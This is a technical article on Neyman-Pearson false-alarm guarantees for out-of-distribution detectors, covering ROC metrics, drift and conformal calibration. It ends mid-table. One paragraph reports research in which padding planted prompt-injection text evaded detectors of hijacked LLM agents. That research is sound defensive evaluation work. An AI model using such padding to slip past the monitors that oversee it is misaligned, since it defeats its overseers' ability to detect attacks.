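# Neyman-Pearson guarantees for out-of-distribution detection under distribution shift

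## What is a Neyman-Pearson guarantee for an outlier detector?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. A classifier trained to recognise ten kinds of object will label a photograph of a house number as one of the ten, often with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a detector to flag unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person or a safe fallback. Inputs from the population the system should handle are called normal, or in-distribution, data, and P denotes their distribution. An outlier is an input from some other distribution, Q, which the detector should flag.

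An outlier detector can raise a false alarm on a normal input or miss an outlier. A Neyman-Pearson guarantee means that the detector's false-alarm rate is at most a chosen level α and that, among all detectors that meet this limit, it misses the fewest outliers. The idea comes from *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), which derives the best rule for choosing between two fully specified distributions. Builders of detectors rarely have even one fully specified distribution, and the normal data may change after deployment.

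### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most detectors give each input a single numerical score for how unusual it looks and flag the input when the score reaches a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write every detector in this form in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering some 40 detection methods. One widely used example is ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). ODIN takes a trained image classifier, rescales its outputs, perturbs the image slightly, and treats the image as unusual if the largest resulting class probability is low.

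*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tests ODIN on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. The threshold was set so that ODIN flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, and ODIN was then tested on three collections of outliers. It missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of those from LSUN and 50.9% of those from SVHN, which contains house numbers. A second detector, SNGP, missed 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0% at the same setting. The false-alarm rate stayed at 5% because it depends only on the CIFAR-10 images. Both the share of missed outliers and which detector missed fewer depended heavily on the collection.

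The Type I error, or false-alarm rate, is the probability that the detector flags an input drawn from P. The Type II error, or missed-detection rate, is the probability that it fails to flag an input drawn from Q. One minus the Type II error is the power, or detection rate. As Neyman and Pearson observed, it is "very easy to control errors of the first kind": one simply makes the flagged region small enough. A detector that flags nothing has a Type I error of zero and is useless. How to strike the balance they left to the user, comparing it to the question of whether a court should worry more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. In the Neyman-Pearson formulation the user answers by choosing α, and the rest is an optimisation problem:

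Minimise the Type II error, subject to Type I error ≤ α.

*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) adopts this as the formal definition of outlier detection when some example outliers are available. Ordinary classification lacks the constraint and minimises the average error over all inputs. By that measure, a detector that never flags anything has an error of only 0.1% if one input in a thousand is an outlier.

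### Why the density ratio is optimal

An invented example with four recognisable kinds of input shows what the best detector has to do.

| Kind of input | Share of normal data, p | Share of outliers, q | Ratio q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.06 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.75 | 15 |

With α = 0.05, the detector may raise false alarms on up to 5% of normal inputs. Flagging B and C, the two rarest kinds of normal input, reaches this limit and catches 7% of the outliers. Flagging D instead also reaches the limit but catches 75%. Rarity under P is therefore a poor guide by itself. The detector should flag the inputs with the highest ratio q/p, the number of outliers caught per false alarm, until it reaches the limit.

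The argument carries over to continuous data, with densities p(x) and q(x) in place of shares. Let R be the region where q(x)/p(x) ≥ λ, with λ chosen so that P(R) = α, and let R′ be the region that some competing detector flags, with P(R′) ≤ α. Write "R only" for the part of R outside R′, and "R′ only" for the reverse. The detectors agree wherever the regions overlap, so their detection rates differ by

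Q(R) − Q(R′) = Q(R only) − Q(R′ only).

Inside R, q is at least λp, so Q(R only) ≥ λP(R only). Outside R, q is less than λp, so Q(R′ only) ≤ λP(R′ only). Therefore

Q(R) − Q(R′) ≥ λ[P(R only) − P(R′ only)] = λ[P(R) − P(R′)] ≥ 0.

No alternative to R that stays within the false-alarm cap catches more outliers. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and the proof is essentially the one from 1933. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a paper on particle-physics measurements, derives the same rule using a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the weight given to false alarms. With that weight, flagging x is worthwhile exactly when q(x) exceeds λp(x).

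Tied scores can prevent a threshold from meeting the cap exactly. With α = 0.06 in the table, flagging only D gives a false-alarm rate 0.01 below the cap, but flagging all of C as well would exceed it. The optimal detector therefore flags D and a random third of C. With continuous scores, some λ usually meets the cap exactly, so no randomization is needed.

### The Gaussian example

Suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of outliers follow N(2,1). At a score s the density ratio is exp(2s − 2). It rises with s, so putting a threshold on the ratio is the same as putting one on the score. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 1.645, since 5% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point. An outlier escapes when its score falls below 1.645, which happens with probability

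Φ(1.645 − 2) = Φ(−0.355) ≈ 0.36,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). The detector catches 64% of outliers, and by the lemma no other rule based on this score catches more at the same false-alarm rate.

Neyman and Pearson worked through this case and found that the threshold does not depend on where the outlier mean lies, provided that it lies above the normal mean. Without that condition, no single detector is best against all outlier distributions. If the outliers follow N(−2,1), the best detector flags low scores, and a detector that flags scores above +1.645 catches only about one outlier in 7,500. If the outliers have mean 0 but cluster more tightly than normal inputs do, the density ratio peaks at 0, and the best detector flags scores near 0, which are the most typical of normal inputs.

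The guarantee is also about long-run frequencies. Neyman and Pearson called a test a "rule of behaviour" that keeps its user from being wrong too often over many cases, and they made no claim about any particular case. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers. The detector above flags about 64 of the 100 outliers and about 495 of the 9,900 normal inputs, so only about 11% of the inputs it flags are outliers, even though its false-alarm rate does not exceed α.

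Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Type I error | Type II error | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.355 | 0.361 | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| 1.000 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| 1.645 | 0.050 | 0.361 | 0.639 |
| 2.326 | 0.010 | 0.628 | 0.372 |
| 3.090 | 0.001 | 0.862 | 0.138 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lemma applies at each false-alarm rate separately, so no detector's ROC curve can rise above that of the density ratio at any point. The usual one-number summary is the area under the curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input. In the example, the AUROC of the density ratio is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92.

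A detector can have an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.92 and still miss 36% of outliers at the chosen threshold, because the AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept. Similarly, on real images, ODIN had an AUROC of 90% for the house numbers but missed half of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues lowered the threshold, ODIN missed 17% of the house numbers but flagged 19.6% of the normal images.

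### What FPR95 means

Many benchmarks report FPR95, the false positive rate at the point on the ROC curve where the true positive rate is 95%. Much of the out-of-distribution literature, including the ODIN paper, treats normal data as the positive class. A true positive is then a normal image that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an outlier that it accepts, whereas statisticians use "false positive" to mean a false alarm. Under this convention, a 95% true positive rate means that the detector flags 5% of normal data, so FPR95 is the Type II error at α = 0.05, which is 0.36 in the Gaussian example. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) define FPR95 the same way.

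Zhang and colleagues take outliers as the positive class, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents. FPR95 is then the Type I error at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. In the Gaussian example, both versions of FPR95 equal 0.36 because the two bell curves are mirror images. If the outlier distribution is widened to a standard deviation of 2, FPR95 is 0.43 with inliers as the positive class and 0.90 with outliers as the positive class.

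This confusion makes published numbers hard to compare. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found two well-known papers whose FPR95 columns measure different things, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists studies that cite one another but switch between the definitions without comment. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of outliers taken for normal data, then describes it as a tendency towards "false alarms". In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) label outliers as positive but set the threshold where 95% of normal data are correctly classified. Taken literally, this definition would give every detector an FPR95 of 5%, so they presumably mean the share of missed outliers. From here on, FPR95 always means the Type II error when the detector flags 5% of normal data.

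### Drift, outlier shift, and both

So far we have treated P and Q as fixed, but the medical data of Gutbrod and colleagues show how P can change. One of their classifiers identifies surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations, and its normal data are clear frames from a single hospital. When the surgeon coagulates tissue, smoke fills the picture, so the images look different even though the instruments are the same. This change in the distribution of normal data, from P to P′, is called drift. A threshold that flags 5% of clear frames is not guaranteed to flag only 5% of smoky ones.

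Outlier shift occurs when the outliers available for training differ from those the detector meets in use, while P stays fixed. Kalan and Kpotufe give the examples of a security team that has traffic from one infected device and wants to recognise infections on another, and of doctors who have data on one type of cancer and want to detect a similar type. The detection rate may fall under outlier shift, but the false-alarm cap still holds because the Type I error does not depend on Q.

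The null and alternative distributions can shift together. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, study a source, which supplied the earlier data, and a target, where the detector must work. They stress that a detector whose Type I error is at most α on the source may exceed α on the target. Setting a much stricter limit on the source may bring the target error back to α or below, but the detector would then miss many more outliers.

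Researchers disagree about whether to call smoky frames "normal". Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a good detector should accept it. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that in medicine, where training data are often too scarce for a classifier to cope with such changes, recognising the changed images can be more useful than accepting them. This choice must be made before a Neyman-Pearson analysis, because it determines whether a flagged smoky frame counts as a false alarm or a successful detection. Calling the smoke "drift" treats the frame as normal, so flagging it is a Type I error.

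### One input or a whole batch

A detector of this kind judges each input by itself. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes the task as a hypothesis test on a single sample. Testing whether a whole batch has changed is a different and much easier problem. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best test for n scores from the same distribution compares their average with 1.645/√n. In the Gaussian example, four inputs reduce the Type II error from 0.36 to Φ(1.645 − 4) ≈ 0.009. According to Stein's lemma, which *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) presents alongside the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best Type II error at a fixed Type I error shrinks exponentially as n grows. The rate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q, the average of ln(p/q) over normal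 data, which equals 2 here.

That power does not carry over to individual inputs. When one input in a batch of ten is an outlier, the same test raises an alarm only about 16% of the time, and the alarm doesn't indicate which input caused it. With a very large batch, the test will detect drift too slight to matter much for any single decision. Batch tests are useful for detecting change, but they can't provide a guarantee about the next input.

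### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma assumes that p and q are known, but in practice neither is. Not knowing P is the smaller problem, because setting a threshold requires only the distribution of a one-dimensional score on normal data, and normal data are usually plentiful. A finite sample still gives only an estimate of the threshold, which was 1.645 in the example, so guaranteeing the false-alarm rate requires a separate theorem.

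Q is harder to estimate. A standard method avoids estimating the two densities separately. It trains a classifier on equal numbers of normal inputs and outliers, takes c(x) to be the classifier's estimated probability that x is an outlier, and uses c(x)/(1 − c(x)) as an estimate of q(x)/p(x). This requires outliers to train on. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the method to single pixels and, lacking the real outliers, uses proxies from another source. The lemma's guarantee then applies to detecting the proxies. How well the detector works on the outliers that actually arrive depends on how they are related to the proxies.

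Some assumption about Q is also necessary. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) considered a family of possible outlier distributions as alternatives to P. Building on an earlier result, they proved that if a score assigns the same value to many different inputs, as practical scores do, some distributions other than P produce the same distribution of scores as P. In the Gaussian example, the scores of such outliers would also follow N(0,1), so the detector would flag 5% of them, the same share as of normal inputs.

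Theorems for real data therefore give a weaker guarantee than the lemma. In Kalan and Kpotufe's version, the learned detector's Type I error is at most α + ε₀, where the slack ε₀ usually shrinks like one over the square root of the number of normal examples. The theorem also bounds what they call the excess error, which is the amount by which the detector's Type II error exceeds that of the best detector in some chosen class. An excess error of zero means only that the detector matches the best available one, which in the Gaussian example still misses 36% of the outliers.

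## Why do missed detections matter once false alarms are under control?

A detector can keep its false-alarm rate at α without examining its inputs, by flagging each one at random with probability α. Normal inputs and outliers are then equally likely to be flagged, so the Type I error is α and the Type II error is 1 − α. With α = 0.05, this detector misses 95% of outliers.

Suppose a million inputs include 100 outliers. The random detector raises about 50,000 false alarms and catches 5 outliers on average. The detector from the Gaussian example, with a Type II error of 0.36, raises just as many false alarms and catches 64. A certificate that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% would be true of both detectors, so a buyer could not use it to tell them apart.

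A detector can stay within its false-alarm limit and still detect anomalies at a rate worse than chance. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives an example in which the anomalies are unusually large numbers. One test counts how many values in the sample are no larger than the new one and flags the new value when the count is low. Its false-alarm rate is correct because a normal value is equally likely to take any rank, but it flags small values and almost never a large one. Counting the values that are at least as large gives an equally valid test that catches the anomalies. Conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the scores of held-back normal inputs, have the same problem. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that with a weak score they remain valid but lead to few discoveries. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021)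 points out that calculating the detection rate usually requires assumptions about the outliers and the score that the false-alarm guarantee does not need.

### Missed outliers leave little evidence

False alarms are easy to count. If the true rate is 5%, a test on 10,000 held-back normal inputs will usually estimate it to within about 0.4 percentage points. After deployment, reviewers see every false alarm because someone has to deal with it. Missed outliers are among the unflagged inputs, which people seldom check. In the example, about one unflagged input in 26,000 is an outlier, compared with one in 10,000 for the random detector. An auditor who checked 5,000 unflagged inputs would probably find no outliers in either case.

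Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. At the low false-alarm rates he had in mind, a record that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, whatever the detection rate.

Official records can hide misses too. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) models audits in which every confirmed case is fraud, but an unconfirmed case may be a fraud that nobody audited or that the audit missed. If a share η of frauds goes unrecorded, the recorded rate is (1 − η) times the true rate. A recorded rate of 1% could mean a true rate of 1% with every fraud recorded, or a true rate of 2% with half unrecorded.

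Efforts to reduce false alarms can increase missed detections. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in some circumstance. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. One rule detects programs that load a Windows library used by both backup software and ransomware. In October 2022, maintainers added an exclusion for everything in the "Program Files" folder and asked users, in a comment, to replace the folder with the specific programs they run. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

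Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted a review. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits another of their results. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as on rules that overlapped with others, although a miss matters more when no other rule covers the technique.

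### Adversaries look for the worst case

An average detection rate is a fair guide when outliers arise by accident and future ones resemble those in the test, but a poor one when an attacker can choose the outliers. For example, a detector that catches 99% of attacks of nine kinds and none of a tenth catches about 89% on average if all ten kinds are equally common. If attackers discover the gap and use only the tenth kind, the detector catches nothing, though its false-alarm rate stays the same.

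For this reason *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* considers the lowest detection rate over a set of possible outlier distributions. This rate depends heavily on how large the set is. If the set contains every distribution, no detector can guarantee a rate much higher than that of the random detector, which catches a share α of every kind of outlier.

The weak points are often easy to exploit. In the SigmaHQ rules, a program without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the file-path exclusions, in most cases just by having the right file name. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a similar weakness in detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in text that it reads, and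 the detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent. Only one of the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

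### When false alarms deserve more attention

When outliers are very rare, there is good reason to control false alarms first. The table shows how the results for the million inputs change as the Gaussian detector's false-alarm limit tightens.

| α | False alarms | Outliers caught | Outliers missed | Share of alarms that are real | Caught by the random detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49,995 | 64 | 36 | 0.13% | 5 |
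| 0.01 | 9,999 | 37 | 63 | 0.37% | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 14 | 86 | 1.4% | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 4 | 96 | 4.1% | 0.01 |

Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the detector miss 27 more outliers but removes about 40,000 false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, that saves more than 3,300 hours of work, or about 125 hours for each additional missed outlier.

The density ratio at a threshold, combined with how rare outliers are, determines how many false alarms are added for each extra outlier caught. At 1.645, the threshold for α = 0.05, outliers have 3.6 times the density of normal inputs. But normal inputs outnumber outliers by 9,999 to 1, so lowering the threshold slightly adds about 2,750 false alarms for each extra outlier caught. Choosing α = 0.05 therefore minimises total harm only if a miss is about 2,750 times as harmful as a false alarm. At α = 0.001, the figure is about 150. Which ratio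 is reasonable depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation, gives the example of phoning a customer back before a large transfer. That response may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection. In his network, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms and at most two real ones a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected the person in charge to stop responding. The share can be even lower in practice. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks.

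Yet the detection rate still matters in this argument. Write π for the share of inputs that are outliers and β for the Type II error. When false alarms far outnumber catches, the share of alarms that are real is roughly

π(1 − β)/α.

Halving the detection rate therefore reduces the share of alarms that are real as much as doubling the false-alarm rate does. Axelsson's conclusion follows because the false-alarm rate can vary by many powers of ten, while the detection rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering α increases the share of real alarms only if the detection rate falls by a smaller factor than α. For the random detector, both fall by the same factor, so only 0.01% of its alarms are real at every setting. A limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, is a separate guarantee.

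### How AUROC can mislead

AUROC does not depend on how rare outliers are. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it caught 77% and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, and at an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% would be.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss every outlier at a strict false-alarm limit. For example, a detector that scores 5% of normal inputs above every outlier and the other 95% below every outlier has an AUROC of 0.95, higher than the Gaussian detector's 0.92. But at α = 0.05, it flags only that 5% of normal inputs and no outliers.

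More generally, suppose that a detector catches a share d of outliers at false-alarm rate α. Its ROC curve never falls, so it lies at or below d to the left of α, and between d and 1 to the right. The area under the curve must therefore satisfy

(1 − α)d ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − α(1 − d).

For α = 0.05 and d = 0.5, AUROC could be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.975.

*RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) monitors computer logs for changes in the mix of message types. It divides a log into windows, typically of a minute or an hour, and treats each window as one input. A window's score is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ over all message types, where pᵢ is type i's share of the window and qᵢ is its share of a normal reference sample. RankShift computes a conformal p-value by comparing this score with the scores of a separate set of normal windows, and raises an alert when the p-value is at most α. Ahmed tested it on logs from a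 distributed file system (HDFS) and two supercomputers (BGL and Thunderbird). In HDFS, each input is the set of events for one block of data.

| Log | AUROC | False-alarm rate at α = 0.05 | Detection rate at α = 0.01 | Detection rate at α = 0.05 | Detection rate at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 0.999 | 0.041 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BGL | 0.699 | 0.038 | 0.490 | 0.760 | 0.767 |
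| Thunderbird | 0.983 | 0.046 | 0.024 | 0.213 | 0.527 |

The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% on all three logs, but the detection rate ranged from 21% to 100%. RankShift had a much higher AUROC on Thunderbird than on BGL, but a much lower detection rate at α = 0.05. At α = 0.01, it caught 2.4% of Thunderbird's anomalous windows, while random flagging would have caught 1%.

Ahmed's explanation, that AUROC measures ordering across all thresholds while the detection rate describes a single one, only partly accounts for these results. By the inequality above, Thunderbird's detection rate of 0.213 at α = 0.05 limits its AUROC to about 0.96, and BGL's detection rate of 0.760 implies an AUROC of at least 0.72. The reported AUROCs, 0.983 and 0.699, fall outside these bounds, so they cannot come from the same ROC curves as the detection rates. For AUROC, Ahmed used the first half of each supercomputer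 log as the reference and tested on the second half. For the detection rates, he drew the normal reference, calibration and test windows at random from the second half. On BGL, a random split raised AUROC from 0.699 to 0.923. Thunderbird still shows that a detector can keep to its false-alarm limit and miss nearly four fifths of anomalies, but the contrast with 0.983 exaggerates how far the two measures can disagree on the same data.

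RankShift is more likely to miss changes in common message types than in rare ones, because dividing by qᵢ makes the score much more sensitive to rare types. Ahmed moved messages between types in normal BGL windows without changing the total number of messages. AUROC was 0.787 when all the moved messages went to rare types, but 0.398 when they all went to common types. In the second case, the altered windows tended to score lower than the originals.

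The two kinds of measure often agree. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate at 95% detection for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. But they can disagree, so it makes sense to report both, as *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) does by giving the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate alongside AUROC. On surveillance video, some detectors did little better than chance at a fixed detection rate. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), catching 90% of anomalous frames produced a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour, while flagging 90% of frames at random would produce about 32,400 at ten frames a second.

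### False alarms certified, detection not

Theorems can also leave some missed detections uncontrolled. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied prior-fitted networks, which are trained on millions of synthetic tables and can then use a labelled table to predict labels for new rows without further training. Their monitor, CALD, tests whether a batch of new rows comes from the same distribution as the normal data. Although testing a batch is easier than testing a single input, they could guarantee detection only for extreme shifts.

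CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to label a fixed set of normal rows correctly and to give different predictions than before on the new batch. If the new batch is normal, these aims conflict because the network represents both sets of rows similarly, so the loss on the fixed rows stays high. The loss falls further when the batch is very different, since the aims then barely interfere. CALD repeats the procedure on K batches known to be normal and raises an alarm when the new batch gives an unusually low loss on the fixed rows by comparison.

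The probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration batches. For α = 0.05 and the 50 calibration batches used in the experiments, this bound is about 0.07. The proof makes no assumptions about the outliers, but it does assume that the new normal batch comes from the same distribution as the calibration batches and that the user fixes the training settings in advance.

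The theorem about detection concerns the average gap between the loss after a normal batch and the loss after a shifted one:

average gap ≥ Tη(γ − εB) − a term of order T²η².

T is the number of training steps, η is the size of each step, and B is a constant. γ measures how strongly the two aims conflict on normal data, and ε measures how much the shifted rows still resemble normal ones inside the network. With invented values γ = 0.2 and B = 10, a distant shift with ε = 0.01 gives γ − εB = 0.1, so the theorem guarantees a positive gap if the steps are small enough. A nearby shift with ε = 0.05 gives −0.3, which makes the inequality vacuous, since it would hold even if the two losses were identical.

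Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and none met the condition for a positive guarantee, ε < γ/B. Even a positive average gap would not be enough to determine a detection rate, which also depends on how much the loss varies from batch to batch. They leave that analysis to future work.

CALD often worked well despite the missing guarantee. With a network called TabICL, it caught at least 99% of shifted batches on six of seven datasets where the shift clearly reduced accuracy, and 71% on the seventh. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, it caught all shifted batches with TabICL but only 19% with another network, TabPFN. Nguyen and colleagues used known outliers to help choose the step size for these runs, so the false-alarm theorem does not cover these runs. A step size fixed in advance gave similar average detection, with false-alarm rates close to the theoretical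 limit, which is the same for both networks.

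## How is a false-alarm limit guaranteed from a finite sample?

The threshold of 1.645 in the Gaussian example requires knowing the distribution of normal scores. In practice an engineer has only a calibration set, a sample of normal examples held back from training. The natural choice, the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of this set, is roughly as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested it on the same two bell curves, N(0,1) and N(2,1), using 1,000 simulated data sets with about 500 normal examples in each. Only about half of the resulting detectors had a true Type I error below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

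A guarantee therefore needs a safety margin, which can shrink as the calibration set grows. The results below assume no drift, so calibration examples and future normal inputs are independent draws from the same distribution P.

### Thresholds from ranked scores

The simplest safe threshold is the largest calibration score. Suppose that scores are continuous, and let q be the score that a normal input exceeds with probability α. The true Type I error is above α only if the threshold is below q. For the largest of n scores to be below q, all n must be, and each one is with probability 1 − α. Therefore

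P(Type I error > α) = (1 − α)ⁿ.

With α = 0.05, this probability is 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59. An engineer with 59 calibration examples can therefore be 95% confident that the detector flags at most 5% of normal inputs. This holds for any distribution of normal inputs and any score, even a poor one.

If δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the smallest sufficient sample size n is ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up. That gives 29 examples for α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, and 45 for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10. (Tong and colleagues mistakenly swap these two figures.) Strict limits need far more data. With δ = 0.05, α = 0.01 requires 299 examples, and the rate of 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson considered for his network requires about 300,000.

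Using the largest score costs detection. In the Gaussian example, the median value for the largest of 59 normal scores is 2.27, and a detector with that threshold catches 39% of outliers instead of 64%. With more calibration data, the engineer can choose a lower-ranked score. If the threshold is the k-th smallest score, the Type I error exceeds α when at least k of the n scores are below q. The number below q has a binomial distribution, so

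P(Type I error > α) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

The best choice is the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ. The table shows the result for α = δ = 0.05, with the median outcome in the Gaussian example.

| Calibration examples | Number allowed above the threshold | Median Type I error | Median detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7% | 45% |
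| 500 | 16 | 3.3% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 63% |

Tong and colleagues call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any method that produces a score. It splits the normal examples in half, trains the score on one half together with any example outliers, and sets the threshold with the other half. Using the training half to set the threshold could make it too low, because a trained model often gives its training examples unusually low scores. If scores can tie, the binomial sum is an upper bound on the chance of failure.

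### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value applies the same ranking to one new input. If the input has score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s)/(n + 1),

and the detector flags it when p ≤ α. For example, if 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 0.04.

The proof that this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from P are exchangeable. If the new input is normal and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so p is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. At most α(n + 1) of these values are α or less, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties can only make p larger, so the bound still holds.

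By this argument, 19 calibration examples are enough for α = 0.05. The detector flags a new input only if it scores above all 19, which a normal input does one time in 20. The earlier argument required 59 because it gave a stronger guarantee. The conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as over new inputs. With 19 examples, a given calibration set has a 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, chance of producing a true Type I error above 5%, and a 14% chance of producing one above 10%. Other sets produce lower error rates, which bring the average down to 5%, but an engineer who calibrates once and then uses the detector for years gets the error rate of one set, not the average.

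*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* describes this variation exactly. For continuous scores, the Type I error for a given calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. Its spread relative to α shrinks roughly like 1/√(nα), so a smaller α requires a larger calibration set. With 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the true rate has about a 5.5% chance of exceeding 15%.

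The paper also shows how to raise the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ, they are valid for the calibration set used at every α simultaneously. The engineer can then choose α after seeing the results, which the umbrella algorithm does not allow. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

### Many inputs at once

When a detector checks many inputs and each alarm leads to an expensive investigation, the engineer may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most rα/m, and flags the inputs with the r smallest p-values. A cut-off of rα/m produces on average at most rα false alarms among m inputs, which is a share α of the r flagged.

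Turning this reasoning into a proof is harder for conformal p-values because they all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks more unusual. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, treat this dependence as the main difficulty. The dependence invalidates some familiar methods, such as Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

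*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid because the p-values are positively dependent in a way that the procedure allows. It also proves that the false discovery rate is at most (1 − π)α, where π is the share of outliers among the inputs. This guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

Experiments on seven benchmark data sets used test sets with 10% outliers and a target false discovery rate of 20%. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, and applied a correction that estimates the share of normal inputs. The table gives results for five of the data sets. The third column shows the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across random splits into training and calibration data.

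| Data | Average false discovery rate | Exceeded in a tenth of splits | Detection rate | Detection rate with adjusted p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
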